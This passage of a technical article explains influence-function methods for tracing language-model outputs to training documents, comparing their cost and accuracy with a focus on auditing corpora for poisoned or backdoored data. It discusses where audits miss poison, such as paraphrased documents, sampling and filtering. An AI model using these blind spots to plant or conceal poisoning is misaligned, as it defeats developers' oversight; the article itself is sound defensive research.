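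Earlier work found $v$ without ever writing down $G$, because multiplying $G$ by a vector is much cheaper than storing it. The usual algorithm, LiSSA, starts from $r_0 = \nabla f$ and repeats

$$r_j = \nabla f + \left(I-\alpha(\tilde G+\lambda I)\right) r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde G$ is an estimate of $G$ from a small batch of data and $\alpha$ is a small constant. After enough steps, $\alpha r_j$ is close to $v$. Along a direction with damped curvature $h$, each step shrinks the remaining error by a factor of $1-\alpha h$, so the flattest directions take the longest. Grosse and colleagues point out that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, that each costs at least as much as a gradient, and that the whole process starts again for every new measurement.

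### EK-FAC, step by step

Grosse and colleagues replaced this iteration with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which approximates $G$ in a form that is easy to invert.

It begins by ignoring interactions between layers, so that $G$ breaks up into one block per layer. The blocks are still too large. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, a realistic size in a 7-billion-parameter model, has 45 million weights, so its block of $G$ has $2\times10^{15}$ entries.

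The next step uses the structure of the gradient. A linear layer multiplies its input activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is the outer product $\delta a^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. All 45 million entries therefore come from just 15,104 numbers. The layer's block of $G$ is an average over products of such gradients, and the approximation averages the two parts separately:

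$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[(aa^\top)\otimes(\delta\delta^\top)\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top] = A\otimes S.$$

Here $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix by multiplying every entry of one matrix by every entry of another. The approximation would be exact if $a$ and $\delta$ were independent. In the example, $A$ and $S$ together hold 138 million numbers. Estimating them requires running the model on training text and computing $\delta$ for next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. Using the actual next tokens from the text would give a different matrix with worse properties.

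Then comes the eigenvalue correction. Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalues are the amounts. Let the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ be the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from each matrix, gives a direction in the space of the layer's weights. Without the correction, the curvature in that direction would be the product of the two eigenvalues, so 15,104 numbers would fix all 45 million curvatures. But 45 million numbers are no trouble to store, and EK-FAC measures each one directly as the average squared size of the gradient in that direction:

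$$\Lambda_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q_S^\top\, \nabla_W L\; Q_A\right)_{ij}^2\right].$$

Here too, the gradients come from sampled tokens. The correction matters for language models because a document's gradient is a sum over related tokens. In any given direction, the average square of a sum of $T$ token gradients would be $T$ times that of one token if the gradients were independent, and $T^2$ times if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues fit $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent but measure $\Lambda$ on the real sums, which corrects the size of the curvature in each direction even where the directions are slightly off.

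Inversion is now simple. Arrange the layer's part of $\nabla f$ as a matrix $V$, rotate it into the eigenvector directions, divide each entry by its damped curvature, and rotate back:

$$V' = Q_S^\top V Q_A, \qquad V''_{ij} = \frac{V'_{ij}}{\Lambda_{ij}+\lambda}, \qquad (G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}V \approx Q_S V'' Q_A^\top.$$

Using a new measurement or a different $\lambda$ takes only a few matrix multiplications. On a model with 810 million parameters, the resulting scores agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's did, and both agreed with it more closely than plain gradient products did.

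Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, put the extra storage for the stored matrices at 3 times the size of the weights for a square layer and 5.25 times for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs. To reach 52 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues had to split the largest layers into smaller blocks. They also left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and scored only the layers that process each token separately. Leaving out attention is probably tolerable, because the scored layers hold most of the parameters and Bao and colleagues found that they also account for a disproportionate share of the influence.

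### Scoring only some of the documents

EK-FAC doesn't reduce the work of computing each document's gradient. Computing the gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as one pass of training. Grosse and colleagues estimated that this would cost millions of dollars for the models of 2023, and an auditor who didn't store the gradients would have to pay that again for each measurement. They tried two ways to avoid this expense.

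One method was to preselect passages by word overlap. They used a version of TF-IDF, a standard search technique, to pick the 10,000 passages most similar to the text of the query (the prompt and completion under study), and computed gradients only for those. Each token a passage shares with the query adds to its score, and rarer tokens add more. In a collection of 100 million passages, a shared token adds 0.7 if it occurs in half of them and 13.8 if it occurs in only 100.

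In a poisoning audit, preselection will tend to find documents that contain the trigger if the trigger is a rare phrase and appears in the query. But it can easily miss a document that teaches the same behaviour in other words. In the earlier example, the payroll program that turned off a security check shared little with a prompt about the weather, and other weather programs could fill all 10,000 places. The number sequences that made a model misaligned in the subliminal learning experiments shared almost nothing with the questions that exposed the misalignment. A document that fails preselection never gets a score, so the auditors can't later discover that it mattered. Grosse and colleagues warn that the filter biases the results and hides the more abstract patterns of influence.

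Bao and colleagues preselect documents by meaning instead. They use a small model to turn every document into a vector and keep the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. This should catch paraphrases, but it would still miss the number sequences, which don't resemble the questions in meaning or wording.

The other way was query batching. A document's gradient is the same for every measurement, so one pass over the documents can serve many measurements if all the vectors $v$ fit in memory. Grosse and colleagues made them fit by approximating each layer's part of $v$ with a matrix of rank 32, which is a sum of 32 outer products. For the layer with 45 million weights, this takes about 480,000 numbers. The approximation barely changed the scores, and it let hundreds of measurements share a pass. This suits auditors, because isolating a trigger requires comparing many prompts with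 and without it.

With batching, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens, having estimated that 5 million would usually be enough to find ten passages as influential as the best ten from preselection. Sampling works for ordinary behaviour, to which a great many passages contribute, but much less well for rare poison. Ten million passages are about 5 billion tokens, or 2% of the training data of the 13-billion-parameter model in the 250-document study, so a random sample of this size would contain the equivalent of about five poisoned documents. If the same 250 documents were in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's, the sample would probably contain no poison at all, so an auditor looking for a small group has to score the whole corpus.

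### Compressing the gradients

If the auditor is going to compute every gradient, it makes sense to do it once and store the results, which have to be much smaller than 14 GB each.

The standard tool is random projection, which multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix $P$ with only $k$ rows. The resulting vectors are much shorter, but after suitable scaling their inner products are, on average, the same as before. The auditor can therefore store $P\nabla L(z)$ for each document and do the rest of the calculation, including the Hessian, in $k$ dimensions. However, $P$ itself can take too much memory. According to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), projecting the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers would take a matrix of 128 terabytes.

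Their method, LoGra, avoids this with the same structure that EK-FAC uses. A layer's gradient is a sum of outer products, so one can project the two parts of each product separately:

$$P_{\text{out}}\left(\sum_t \delta_t a_t^\top\right)P_{\text{in}}^\top = \sum_t \left(P_{\text{out}}\delta_t\right)\left(P_{\text{in}}a_t\right)^\top.$$

Computing the right-hand side doesn't require the full gradient, and the two small projection matrices for each layer take about 1 GB in total across all layers. If both projections have 32 rows, each layer's gradient shrinks to a 32-by-32 matrix, or 1,024 numbers.

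Because this space is so small, LoGra can also compute each layer's curvature matrix directly, without a Kronecker approximation. The result is accurate but covers only a few random directions, whereas EK-FAC roughly approximates the curvature in every direction.

Choe and colleagues compared EK-FAC and LoGra on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text. They estimated that EK-FAC would need 11,300 hours on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, to score the text for 256 queries, because it has to recompute the gradients for every small batch of queries. LoGra made a single pass over the data at 4,696 tokens a second, or about 59 hours for the billion tokens. It then scored 79,000 pairs of query and passage a second, compared with 12 for EK-FAC, but needed 3.5 TB of disk space. At the paper's cloud rates of $4 an hour for the chip and 3 cents an hour for a terabyte, the EK-FAC run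 would cost about $45,000 and LoGra's disk space about 10 cents an hour.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced a related method, TrackStar, and applied it to a complete pretraining corpus. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million English web passages. They then scored every candidate passage against each query, without first using word matching to narrow the set.

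In LoGra and TrackStar, a larger projection gives better scores but takes more disk space, and the curvature matrix grows with the square of the number of stored values per layer. In practice, about 100,000 values per layer is the most that fits. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Instead of the projected matrix $M$, it stores two vectors $u$ and $v$ with $M\approx uv^\top$. For a 32-by-32 matrix, this means storing 64 numbers instead of 1,024, and the inner product of two such matrices is $(u\cdot u')(v\cdot v')$.

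On OLMo-3-7B, an open model, the two vectors kept only 31% to 39% of the squared length of the projected gradient. The method is still worthwhile because the space saved allows a much larger projection. Li and colleagues rated each method by taking one further training step on the eight documents it ranked highest and measuring how much more probable the query's answer became. LoGra's documents raised the probability by 0.55 percentage points, with 1,639 GiB stored. LoRIF's documents raised it by 0.50 points with 81 GiB stored, and by 0.99 points with 647 GiB.

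For the curvature, LoRIF finds the $r$ directions in which the stored gradients vary most and ignores the rest. If $g_f$ and $g_z$ are the compressed gradients of the measurement and the document, $w_j$ is the $j$-th of these directions and $\sigma_j^2$ its curvature, the score is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) \approx -\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[g_f\cdot g_z - \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^2+\lambda}\,(g_f\cdot w_j)(g_z\cdot w_j)\right].$$

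This is plain gradient similarity minus most of the similarity along the common directions. A direction that matters only to a few unusual documents keeps its full weight, which is useful when looking for poisoned documents.

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) presents another method, which may be less suitable for finding small groups of documents. The method chooses which directions to store instead of using random ones, and keeps only the sign of each coordinate, which takes one bit, plus one scale per layer. On OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, it used less than 16 KB per document and remained competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much. The paper proves that an idealised version of this choice is optimal when the measurements are not known in advance. But the proof averages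 the error over all training documents, and 250 documents out of many millions hardly affect that average. The method could therefore drop the directions that distinguish those 250 documents from the rest, while a random projection keeps a little of every direction.

The published runs differ a great deal in scale:

| Method | Curvature it keeps | Largest model | Documents scored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
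| EK-FAC | All directions, approximately | 52 billion parameters | At least 10 million passages |
| LoGra | Full matrix per layer, after projection | 8 billion | 1 billion tokens |
| TrackStar | Approximate matrix, after projection | 8 billion | Up to 365 million passages |
| LoRIF | The $r$ strongest directions per layer | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples |

A benchmark that uses a large model may still cover little training data. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several attribution methods on a model with 110 billion parameters using only four H200 chips, but they scored just 512 training sequences in their benchmark.

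### Cheaper substitutes

The simplest way to save more computation is to drop the Hessian and compare gradients directly. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) do this with LoRIF's pairs of vectors in *Follow the Gradient*. They built their method, SimpleLoRIF, to filter fine-tuning data for safety. It also uses gradients only from the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up a language model. The backward pass, which computes gradients, normally takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards. It starts from the last block, so the computer can stop after four.

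Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks by testing how well similarity to the training data predicted which mathematics problems a model would newly get right. Four blocks gave an AUROC of 0.684 and a speedup of about 92%. Two blocks gave an AUROC of only 0.65, and six or eight added little.

They argue that they can leave out the curvature because they only need to rank documents, not predict the size of an effect. This isn't quite convincing, since the inverse Hessian also changes the ranking. In Li and colleagues' test on OLMo-3-7B, leaving it out cut the gain in probability from 0.55 to 0.41 percentage points. In Grosse and colleagues' comparison, the top passages ranked by plain gradient products had no noticeable relationship to the query, while those ranked using EK-FAC clearly overlapped with it.

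An audit restricted to the last four blocks might miss documents that teach a behaviour in different words, which word-based preselection also misses. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread about evenly over the layers, but that the most abstract connections were in the middle layers and the last layers stayed closer to the wording.

Another approach is to compute influence for a small sample and train a fast model to predict the rest. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) calculates the gradient similarities between a few hundred or more documents and queries, then trains an encoder, a small model that turns text into a vector, so that ranking the documents by vector similarity gives the same order. Scoring a new document then takes one run of the 68-million-parameter encoder. This was 35 times as fast as LoGra on the 4-billion-parameter model being imitated, and 18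 times as fast as LoGra on a smaller stand-in for that model.

In one test, the method had to find 66 toxic conversations in a pool of 10,000. It took 126 seconds, plus 247 seconds to set up, and reached an AUPRC of 0.65. LESS, a gradient method that also leaves out the Hessian, took 4,801 seconds and reached 0.66. Without its imitation training, the encoder reached only 0.54. Kachler and colleagues report that performance drops significantly on kinds of text that the encoder didn't see during training, and they recommend LESS or LoGra when the data can come from any source. A poisoned document may well be the only one of its kind in the corpus. An encoder trained on a sample without any poison would have little chance of learning that such a document has an unusual gradient.

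*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse et al., 2026) infers each document's contribution from the effects of groups of documents, without computing document gradients. It assigns every training document at random to several of $K$ overlapping subsets. For each subset, it trains a steering operator, a small add-on that takes the model's activations and shifts its output probabilities. The operator is trained to make the subset's documents more probable without changing predictions on other documents. Another term in the training loss encourages the effects of different subsets to add up.

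To investigate an output, STRIDE applies each operator in turn and records the change in loss, which gives $K$ numbers $y$. If $M$ is the table showing which documents are in which subsets, the documents' influences $w$ should satisfy $y\approx Mw$. There are far more documents than subsets, so this has infinitely many solutions. STRIDE picks one with few nonzero entries by minimising

$$\tfrac12\lVert y-Mw\rVert_2^2+\mu\lVert w\rVert_1,$$

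where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute influences and $\mu$ sets how strongly to favour a short list.

On a model with 1.38 billion parameters and 500 queries, STRIDE took 9.9 hours on one H100. Extrapolating from partial runs, Dagli and colleagues estimate that LoGra would have taken 52.3 hours and AirRep, another trained encoder, 116.1 hours. In their pretraining tests, STRIDE's scores also predicted the results of retraining better than the other methods' scores did. The operators learn only from the original model and the documents, and retrained models are used only in the evaluation, although Dagli and colleagues describe the operators as grounded in retraining.

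STRIDE's bias toward short lists is a problem in a poisoning audit because it assumes that a few documents account for the output, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. If thousands of documents each contributed a little, STRIDE would still tend to return a short list. It may also fail to recover a real group of poisoned documents if the group is too big. In theory, the number of subsets has to grow roughly as $k\ln(n/k)$ to recover $k$ influential documents out of $n$. Dagli and colleagues' largest setting has 1,000 subsets and 11.4 million documents. At that size, the expression gives 617 for 50 influential documents and about 2,700 for 250. The theory leaves out a constant factor, so these figures are only a guide, but someone searching for 250 documents should probably use more than 1,000 subsets.

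### What ten billion documents would cost

A corpus of 15 trillion tokens holds about ten billion documents if the average length is 1,500 tokens. No published run comes near that size, so this estimate extrapolates from a smaller one. Reddy and colleagues embedded 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100s, or roughly 117,000 examples per GPU per hour. At that rate, ten billion documents would take about 85,000 GPU-hours, or three and a half days on a thousand GPUs.

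This is a rough extrapolation from a favourable case. Li and colleagues' timings for LoRIF, which covers all the linear layers, give much higher figures:

| Run | Documents | GPU-hours used | GPU-hours for ten billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleLoRIF, last four blocks only | 939,343 | 8 | 85,000 |
| LoRIF on OLMo-3-7B, at most 1,024 tokens each | 2.2 million | 68 | 310,000 |
| LoRIF on Apertus-70B, at most 512 tokens each | 3.8 million | 372 | 980,000 |

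The LoRIF runs used H200s, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. Computing time also depends on the number of layers, the size of the model and the length of the documents. LoRIF cut off long examples, which saves time but leaves the rest of their text unscored. At LoGra's speed on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, processing all 15 trillion tokens without truncation would take about 890,000 GPU-hours on the older A100. A realistic range is therefore tens of thousands to around a million GPU-hours, and more for models larger than these.

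Storage is less of an obstacle if the gradients are compressed. Uncompressed gradients from a 7-billion-parameter model would take 140 exabytes for ten billion documents. The more compact version of LoRIF on OLMo-3-7B used about 40 KB per example, which would take 400 terabytes for the same number of documents. At 16 KB each, they would take 160 terabytes. Reading the compressed gradients back is also fairly quick. At the speed Li and colleagues measured, one H200 could score all ten billion documents against a batch of 1,000 queries in about 45 hours.

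Nearly all the work is therefore in computing the gradients once, and compression barely reduces it. Preparing the OLMo-3-7B data took about 68 hours with either LoGra or LoRIF, although one stored twenty times as much as the other. Auditing fine-tuning data already takes little compute by the standards of a company that trains its own models. Auditing a whole pretraining corpus, with every layer included, takes roughly as much compute as another pass of training.

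A developer could avoid the extra pass by saving compressed gradients during training, which already computes them. Liu and colleagues' software can capture each document's gradient from an existing training run without changes to the training code. Those gradients are calculated from the parameters at each moment of training, not from the finished model's, so the scores would be closer to TracIn's than to an influence function's. The developer would also have to decide to save the gradients before anyone had found a problem with the model.

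## How well the estimates match retraining

Influence scores are useful to an auditor only if the documents with high scores really did more than others to cause the output. The obvious check is to compare the scores with leave-one-out effects, but each of those takes a whole training run. Researchers therefore mostly use other tests, which differ in what they can show:

| Test | What the scores have to predict | What a good result leaves open |
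| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out retraining | The change in the output after removing one document | Whether the other scores are right |
| Correlation with the PBRF | The effect of reweighting a document while the model stays close to its finished state | Whether retraining would have the same effect |
| Linear datamodeling score (LDS) | The order of the outputs of models trained on random subsets | Whether the few highest-ranked documents matter |
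| Controlled removal | Which documents carry a property that the model learned from them | Whether the method works for properties that nobody can filter for |

A method can do well on one test and badly on another. In the digit classifiers that Bae and colleagues studied, for example, the estimates matched the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) far better than they matched retraining.

### How the linear datamodeling score works

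The LDS gets more out of each training run than leave-one-out retraining does. Researchers train several models, each on a random subset of the documents, and record the measurement $f$ for each model. To predict $f$ for a subset $S_k$, they add up the scores $w_i$ of the documents in it:

$$\hat f(S_k)=\sum_{z_i\in S_k} w_i.$$

A positive $w_i$ here means that document $z_i$ raises $f$. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values. With $K$ subsets and no ties,

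$$\text{LDS}=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)},$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between the predicted and actual ranks of subset $k$. A perfect prediction of the order gives 1, and random scores give about 0.

Suppose there are four training documents, A, B, C and D, and an attribution method gives them scores of 5, 2, 1 and 0 for the log-probability of a vulnerable completion. We train four models on two documents each, with these invented results:

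| Training documents | Predicted sum | Predicted rank | Log-probability after retraining | Actual rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 7 | 1 | −3.0 | 2 |
| A and D | 5 | 2 | −2.0 | 1 |
| B and C | 3 | 3 | −6.0 | 4 |
| C and D | 1 | 4 | −5.0 | 3 |

Every rank is off by one, so $\sum d_k^2=4$ and the LDS is $1-24/60=0.6$. The scores correctly identify A as the document that matters most, but they put B and D in the wrong order. B has the higher score, yet replacing B with D raised the log-probability both times.

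Four subsets are far too few for a real test, because random scores would reach an LDS of 0.6 or more about one time in five. Researchers use many more subsets when they can, and average the LDS over many queries.

### Results from 1.6 million to 1.38 billion parameters

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues ran the first tests of EK-FAC on language models, comparing its scores with the PBRF. The two agreed well, which supported EK-FAC as a way to compute the formula. But the tests didn't involve retraining, so they couldn't show whether the formula predicts what retraining would do.

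In 2025, Bao and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.612 between influence scores from EK-FAC and those from conjugate gradient, a slow iterative solver whose scores they treated as the correct answer. They used a small transformer with about 1.6 million parameters in the layers they analysed, and paired each of ten test passages with 500 training passages. They didn't retrain any models to produce the ground truth, so the figure isn't an LDS, though it is easy to misread as one. Of the five sources of disagreement that Bae and colleagues listed, this test covers only the numerical solver.

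On the same test, LiSSA reached 0.518, plain gradient products 0.219 and TRAK 0.013. TRAK estimates influence from several models trained on random subsets, so its low score may only mean that it estimates a different quantity from the one conjugate gradient calculates. EK-FAC has a clearer advantage in speed. After about 70 minutes of preparation, it scored 500 passages in under 4 seconds, while conjugate gradient took 15 minutes.

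Dagli and colleagues did compare scores with retraining when they tested STRIDE, their method based on steering operators. They used four sizes of model, 500 queries and 256 random subsets, each containing about 30% of the training data. These are the average LDS values for pretraining:

| Method | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.38B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RDS (similarity of the model's activations) | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.074 |
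| TF-IDF (shared words) | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| GTE (a general text encoder) | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| AirRep (an encoder trained for attribution) | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | Too slow to run |
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |

None of these values is high. A rank correlation of 0.167 accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ranks. LoGra, the only influence-function method in the table, scored about 0.03 higher than simple word matching, and at the largest model size it scored lower than a text encoder that doesn't use the audited model. Results also varied widely between queries. At 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE's LDS had a standard deviation of 0.131, so if the values follow a bell curve, the correlation was negative for about one query in ten.

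The comparison somewhat favours STRIDE. Its training loss includes a term that makes the effects of subsets add up, which is the assumption behind the LDS. Without this term, its score at the largest size fell from 0.167 to 0.092. The LoGra baseline used projections of rank 8, and larger projections generally give better scores. If rank 8 applies to both sides of each layer, it leaves 64 numbers per layer, compared with 1,024 at rank 32.

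Bao and colleagues' 0.612 comes from a different test than these values. They ranked individual passages and compared the ranking with another calculation of the same formula, while Dagli and colleagues ranked subsets and compared them with retrained models. The difference between the results therefore doesn't show that influence functions get worse as models grow. Dagli and colleagues' table, which uses the same test throughout, shows no clear trend with model size.

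The pretraining comparison doesn't include TracIn, but Dagli and colleagues tested it on a fine-tuned language model with 500 million parameters. They ran TracIn on only the final checkpoint, which gives up the method's main advantage, and its LDS ranged from 0.09 to 0.15 across four datasets. LoGra ranged from 0.07 to 0.25 and STRIDE from 0.16 to 0.40. AirRep beat STRIDE on two of the four datasets.

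The highest values all come from SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers that is the closest to an auditor's concerns. But that test used only five subsets. With so few, random scores often produce large correlations, and averaging over 500 queries doesn't fully fix this because every query uses the same five models. Even TF-IDF scored 0.25 there, compared with 0.03 to 0.07 on the other datasets.

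### The case against influence functions

Li, Zhao and colleagues conclude in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024, published at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025) that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on small datasets where they could say in advance which examples should matter. They tested LiSSA, plain gradient products and DataInf, a fast approximation designed for LoRA fine-tuning. They also tried an alternative, RepSim, which ranks training examples by how similar their activations are to the query's.

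This is how often the top-ranked example was of the expected kind:

| Expected kind of example | Three gradient methods | RepSim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, 20 of 40 examples | 83–95% | 98–100% |
| Harmful, 20 of 250 examples | 0.1–21% | 96–98% |
| Same emotion as the query, out of 5 | 27–44% | 89–92% |
| Same grammatical operation, out of 10 | 14–54% | 100% |
| Same type of arithmetic problem, out of 10 | 94–99% | 100% |
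| Same backdoor trigger, only one in the data | 72–82% | 100% |
| Same backdoor trigger, five in the data | 16–43% | 96–100% |

The second row is the most worrying for an auditor. Fine-tuning on the 250 examples, 20 of them harmful, made Llama 2 comply with about 90% of harmful requests, whereas fine-tuning on benign examples alone left the rate below 1%. The harmful examples were therefore clearly responsible as a group. Yet on Llama 2 the gradient methods ranked one of them first at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 8% for picking at random. In one case, they traced an explanation of how to commit insider trading to harmless examples about recycling paper and linear regression. Two of the three methods almost never succeeded, which suggests a systematic error. Perhaps a few benign examples with large gradients came first for nearly every query.

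The first of three causes that Li and colleagues propose is that approximating the inverse Hessian loses the information it should add. They argue that a fine-tuned model's Hessian $H$ has low rank, so $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$ and the method reduces to comparing gradients. Their results fit this argument, since LiSSA and plain gradient products scored almost the same in most tests. But the Hessian becomes irrelevant only if the damping $\lambda$ is far above the curvature in every direction, which low rank does not guarantee. If a few directions have high curvature, the correction still matters there, and most gradients may well be large in those directions. The experiments may therefore be a better test of the damping and the solvers than of the formula.

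Another proposed cause is that nobody knows when fine-tuning has converged. In tests, the gradient methods' accuracy rose and fell as training continued, while RepSim stayed accurate. This fluctuation is a problem for anyone who has only the final checkpoint.

Their most fundamental objection is that a change in parameters does not reliably indicate a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13, and so did fine-tuning it on benign ones, but only the harmful examples removed its safeguards. This is a weak argument against influence functions, because an influence score depends on the direction of the parameter shift as well as its length.

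RepSim's success also needs careful interpretation, because a similarity method finds examples that look like the query whether or not the model learned from them. Dagli and colleagues leaked benchmark problems into training data and used AirRep's encoder to look for the copies. It found 90% of the copies of problems the model had memorised and 94% of the copies of problems it had not. RepSim might be better at telling memorised problems from the rest because it uses the model's own activations, but the tasks in the table don't test this.

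Li and colleagues also checked the class-based tasks by fine-tuning new models on only the examples each method selected. For emotion and grammar, RepSim's selections produced better models than the gradient methods' selections did, so RepSim's examples didn't just look more relevant. The study didn't test EK-FAC, and all its models used LoRA, so its results don't settle how well the better approximations work on pretraining data.

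### A test with known causes

*Under the Influence* (2026) tests influence functions on pretraining data without assuming that documents of the right kind were influential. Sindlinger and colleagues choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and find the training sentences that have it. They train one model on all the data and another without those sentences. They keep only the test items that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong, then check whether the removed sentences are among the ten that influence functions rank as most influential.

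The models were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and the largest had 356 million parameters. Three methods were used to score samples of 5 million sentences: GradSim, which compares gradients without a Hessian; TrackStar; and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. All three scaled the gradients to unit length. The baseline was BM25, a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

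For grammar, each test item was a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one. The researchers ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on the two. At 5.6 billion tokens, these are the percentages of the top ten that contained the construction:

| Construction and correct example | Test items | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
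| Quantifier after "there": "There are few cars" | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% | Below K-FAC |
| Word that needs a negative: "I'm not playing anymore" | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% | Below K-FAC |
| Order of words in a question: "Which girls ran?" | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% | About equal to K-FAC |
| Reflexive pronoun: "The boy hurt himself" | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% | 100% |

K-FAC was the best influence method for every construction, which is some evidence that using the Hessian helps. The amount of training data made little difference except for reflexives, where results were considerably better for models trained on less data.

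Reflexives were an easy test for BM25, which scored perfectly on them. The correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the pronoun, such as "himself" or "herself", and the researchers identified the relevant training sentences by looking for such pronouns, so a search for the pronoun was almost certain to find them. For "I'm not playing anymore", the correct and incorrect sentences differ in the word "not", but the relevant training sentences are those with words like "anymore", so word matching searches for the wrong word. For an auditor, this suggests running a text search first if a distinctive word separates the bad output from the good one, since the search takes almost no compute.

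The influence methods also did better than the percentages suggest. Most of the other sentences in K-FAC's top ten were grammatically related to the construction. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "the boy". Some of the apparent misses may also be errors in the filters. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for question order missed 38% of the sentences it should have caught.

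Results for facts were worse. The researchers used statements such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and counted a training sentence as a hit if it mentioned both Warsaw and Poland. At most 35% of the top ten sentences were hits in Common Corpus, and at most 26% for a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, and K-FAC was nearly as good. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names, and 22%, including some of the same sentences, were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these errors to the scaling to unit length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

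BM25 did worse than the best influence method on facts, mainly because of how the test was set up. The test compared a correct statement with an incorrect one, and comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" cancels the word "Paris" and leaves a search for "France". When the researchers ranked by the correct statement alone, BM25 improved substantially. Bao and colleagues found that their version of influence functions beat BM25 at finding sentences that state a fact, but only when the damping was small. With large damping, it had almost no advantage over plain gradient products.

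For reflexives and for words that need a negative, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone found far fewer relevant sentences than ranking by the comparison with an incorrect sentence. The comparison made little difference for the other two constructions and for facts. An auditor can't know beforehand which case applies, so it is safer to write a matched safe completion for comparison every time.

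### Is retraining the right standard?

Retraining often doesn't give the stable answer that these comparisons assume, because training starts from random parameters and processes the documents in a random order. Two models trained on the same data will differ a little in almost every output.

Suppose a log-probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one document changes it by 0.001. If we train $n$ models with the document and $n$ without it, the standard error of the difference is $0.1\sqrt{2/n}$. We would need 80,000 models of each kind to reduce that error to half the size of the effect. A single retraining would mostly measure noise, so even a perfect estimate of the effect would correlate only weakly with the retraining result.

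Some of this noise probably affects the results in *Under the Influence*, since each model was trained only once. At 68 million tokens, only the full model was right on 276 of the 1,000 reflexive items, and only the filtered model was right on 312. At 5.6 billion tokens, these counts were 354 and 103. If chance differences are about equally common in both directions, roughly 100 of the 354 items used in the test didn't depend on the removed sentences. For facts in Wikipedia, the counts were 261 and 158. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the 158 could also arise because removing sentences about Warsaw removes a tempting wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Either way, these figures may help explain why reflexives and facts had the weakest results.

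Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, address this randomness by asking how a document affects the whole range of models that training might produce, instead of just one of them. This question suits a developer who is deciding whether to remove a document before the next training run. But an auditor investigating a failure in one particular model may want to know what happened in the run that produced it.

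MAGIC, a 2025 method by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, fixes the initial parameters, the order of the documents and every other random choice. Training is then deterministic, so the effect of giving a document slightly more weight has an exact value. MAGIC calculates this value by working backwards through all the training steps, which gives every document's score for one measurement at once. This avoids the main problems with the influence formula, which assumes that training reached a minimum and uses the curvature at the end in place of the course of training.

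MAGIC needs at least as much computation as another training run for each measurement. Sindlinger and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it scales poorly to many queries. An auditor can reduce the computation by averaging many prompts into one measurement, and the method may be quite practical for a small fine-tuning run. For pretraining, a single measurement would take at least about as much work as computing compressed gradients for the whole corpus, and those gradients can be reused for any number of measurements. The auditor would also need the exact training code and a record of all the random choices. SOURCE, a 2024 method that needs less computation, approximates the training process in segments instead of going back through every step.

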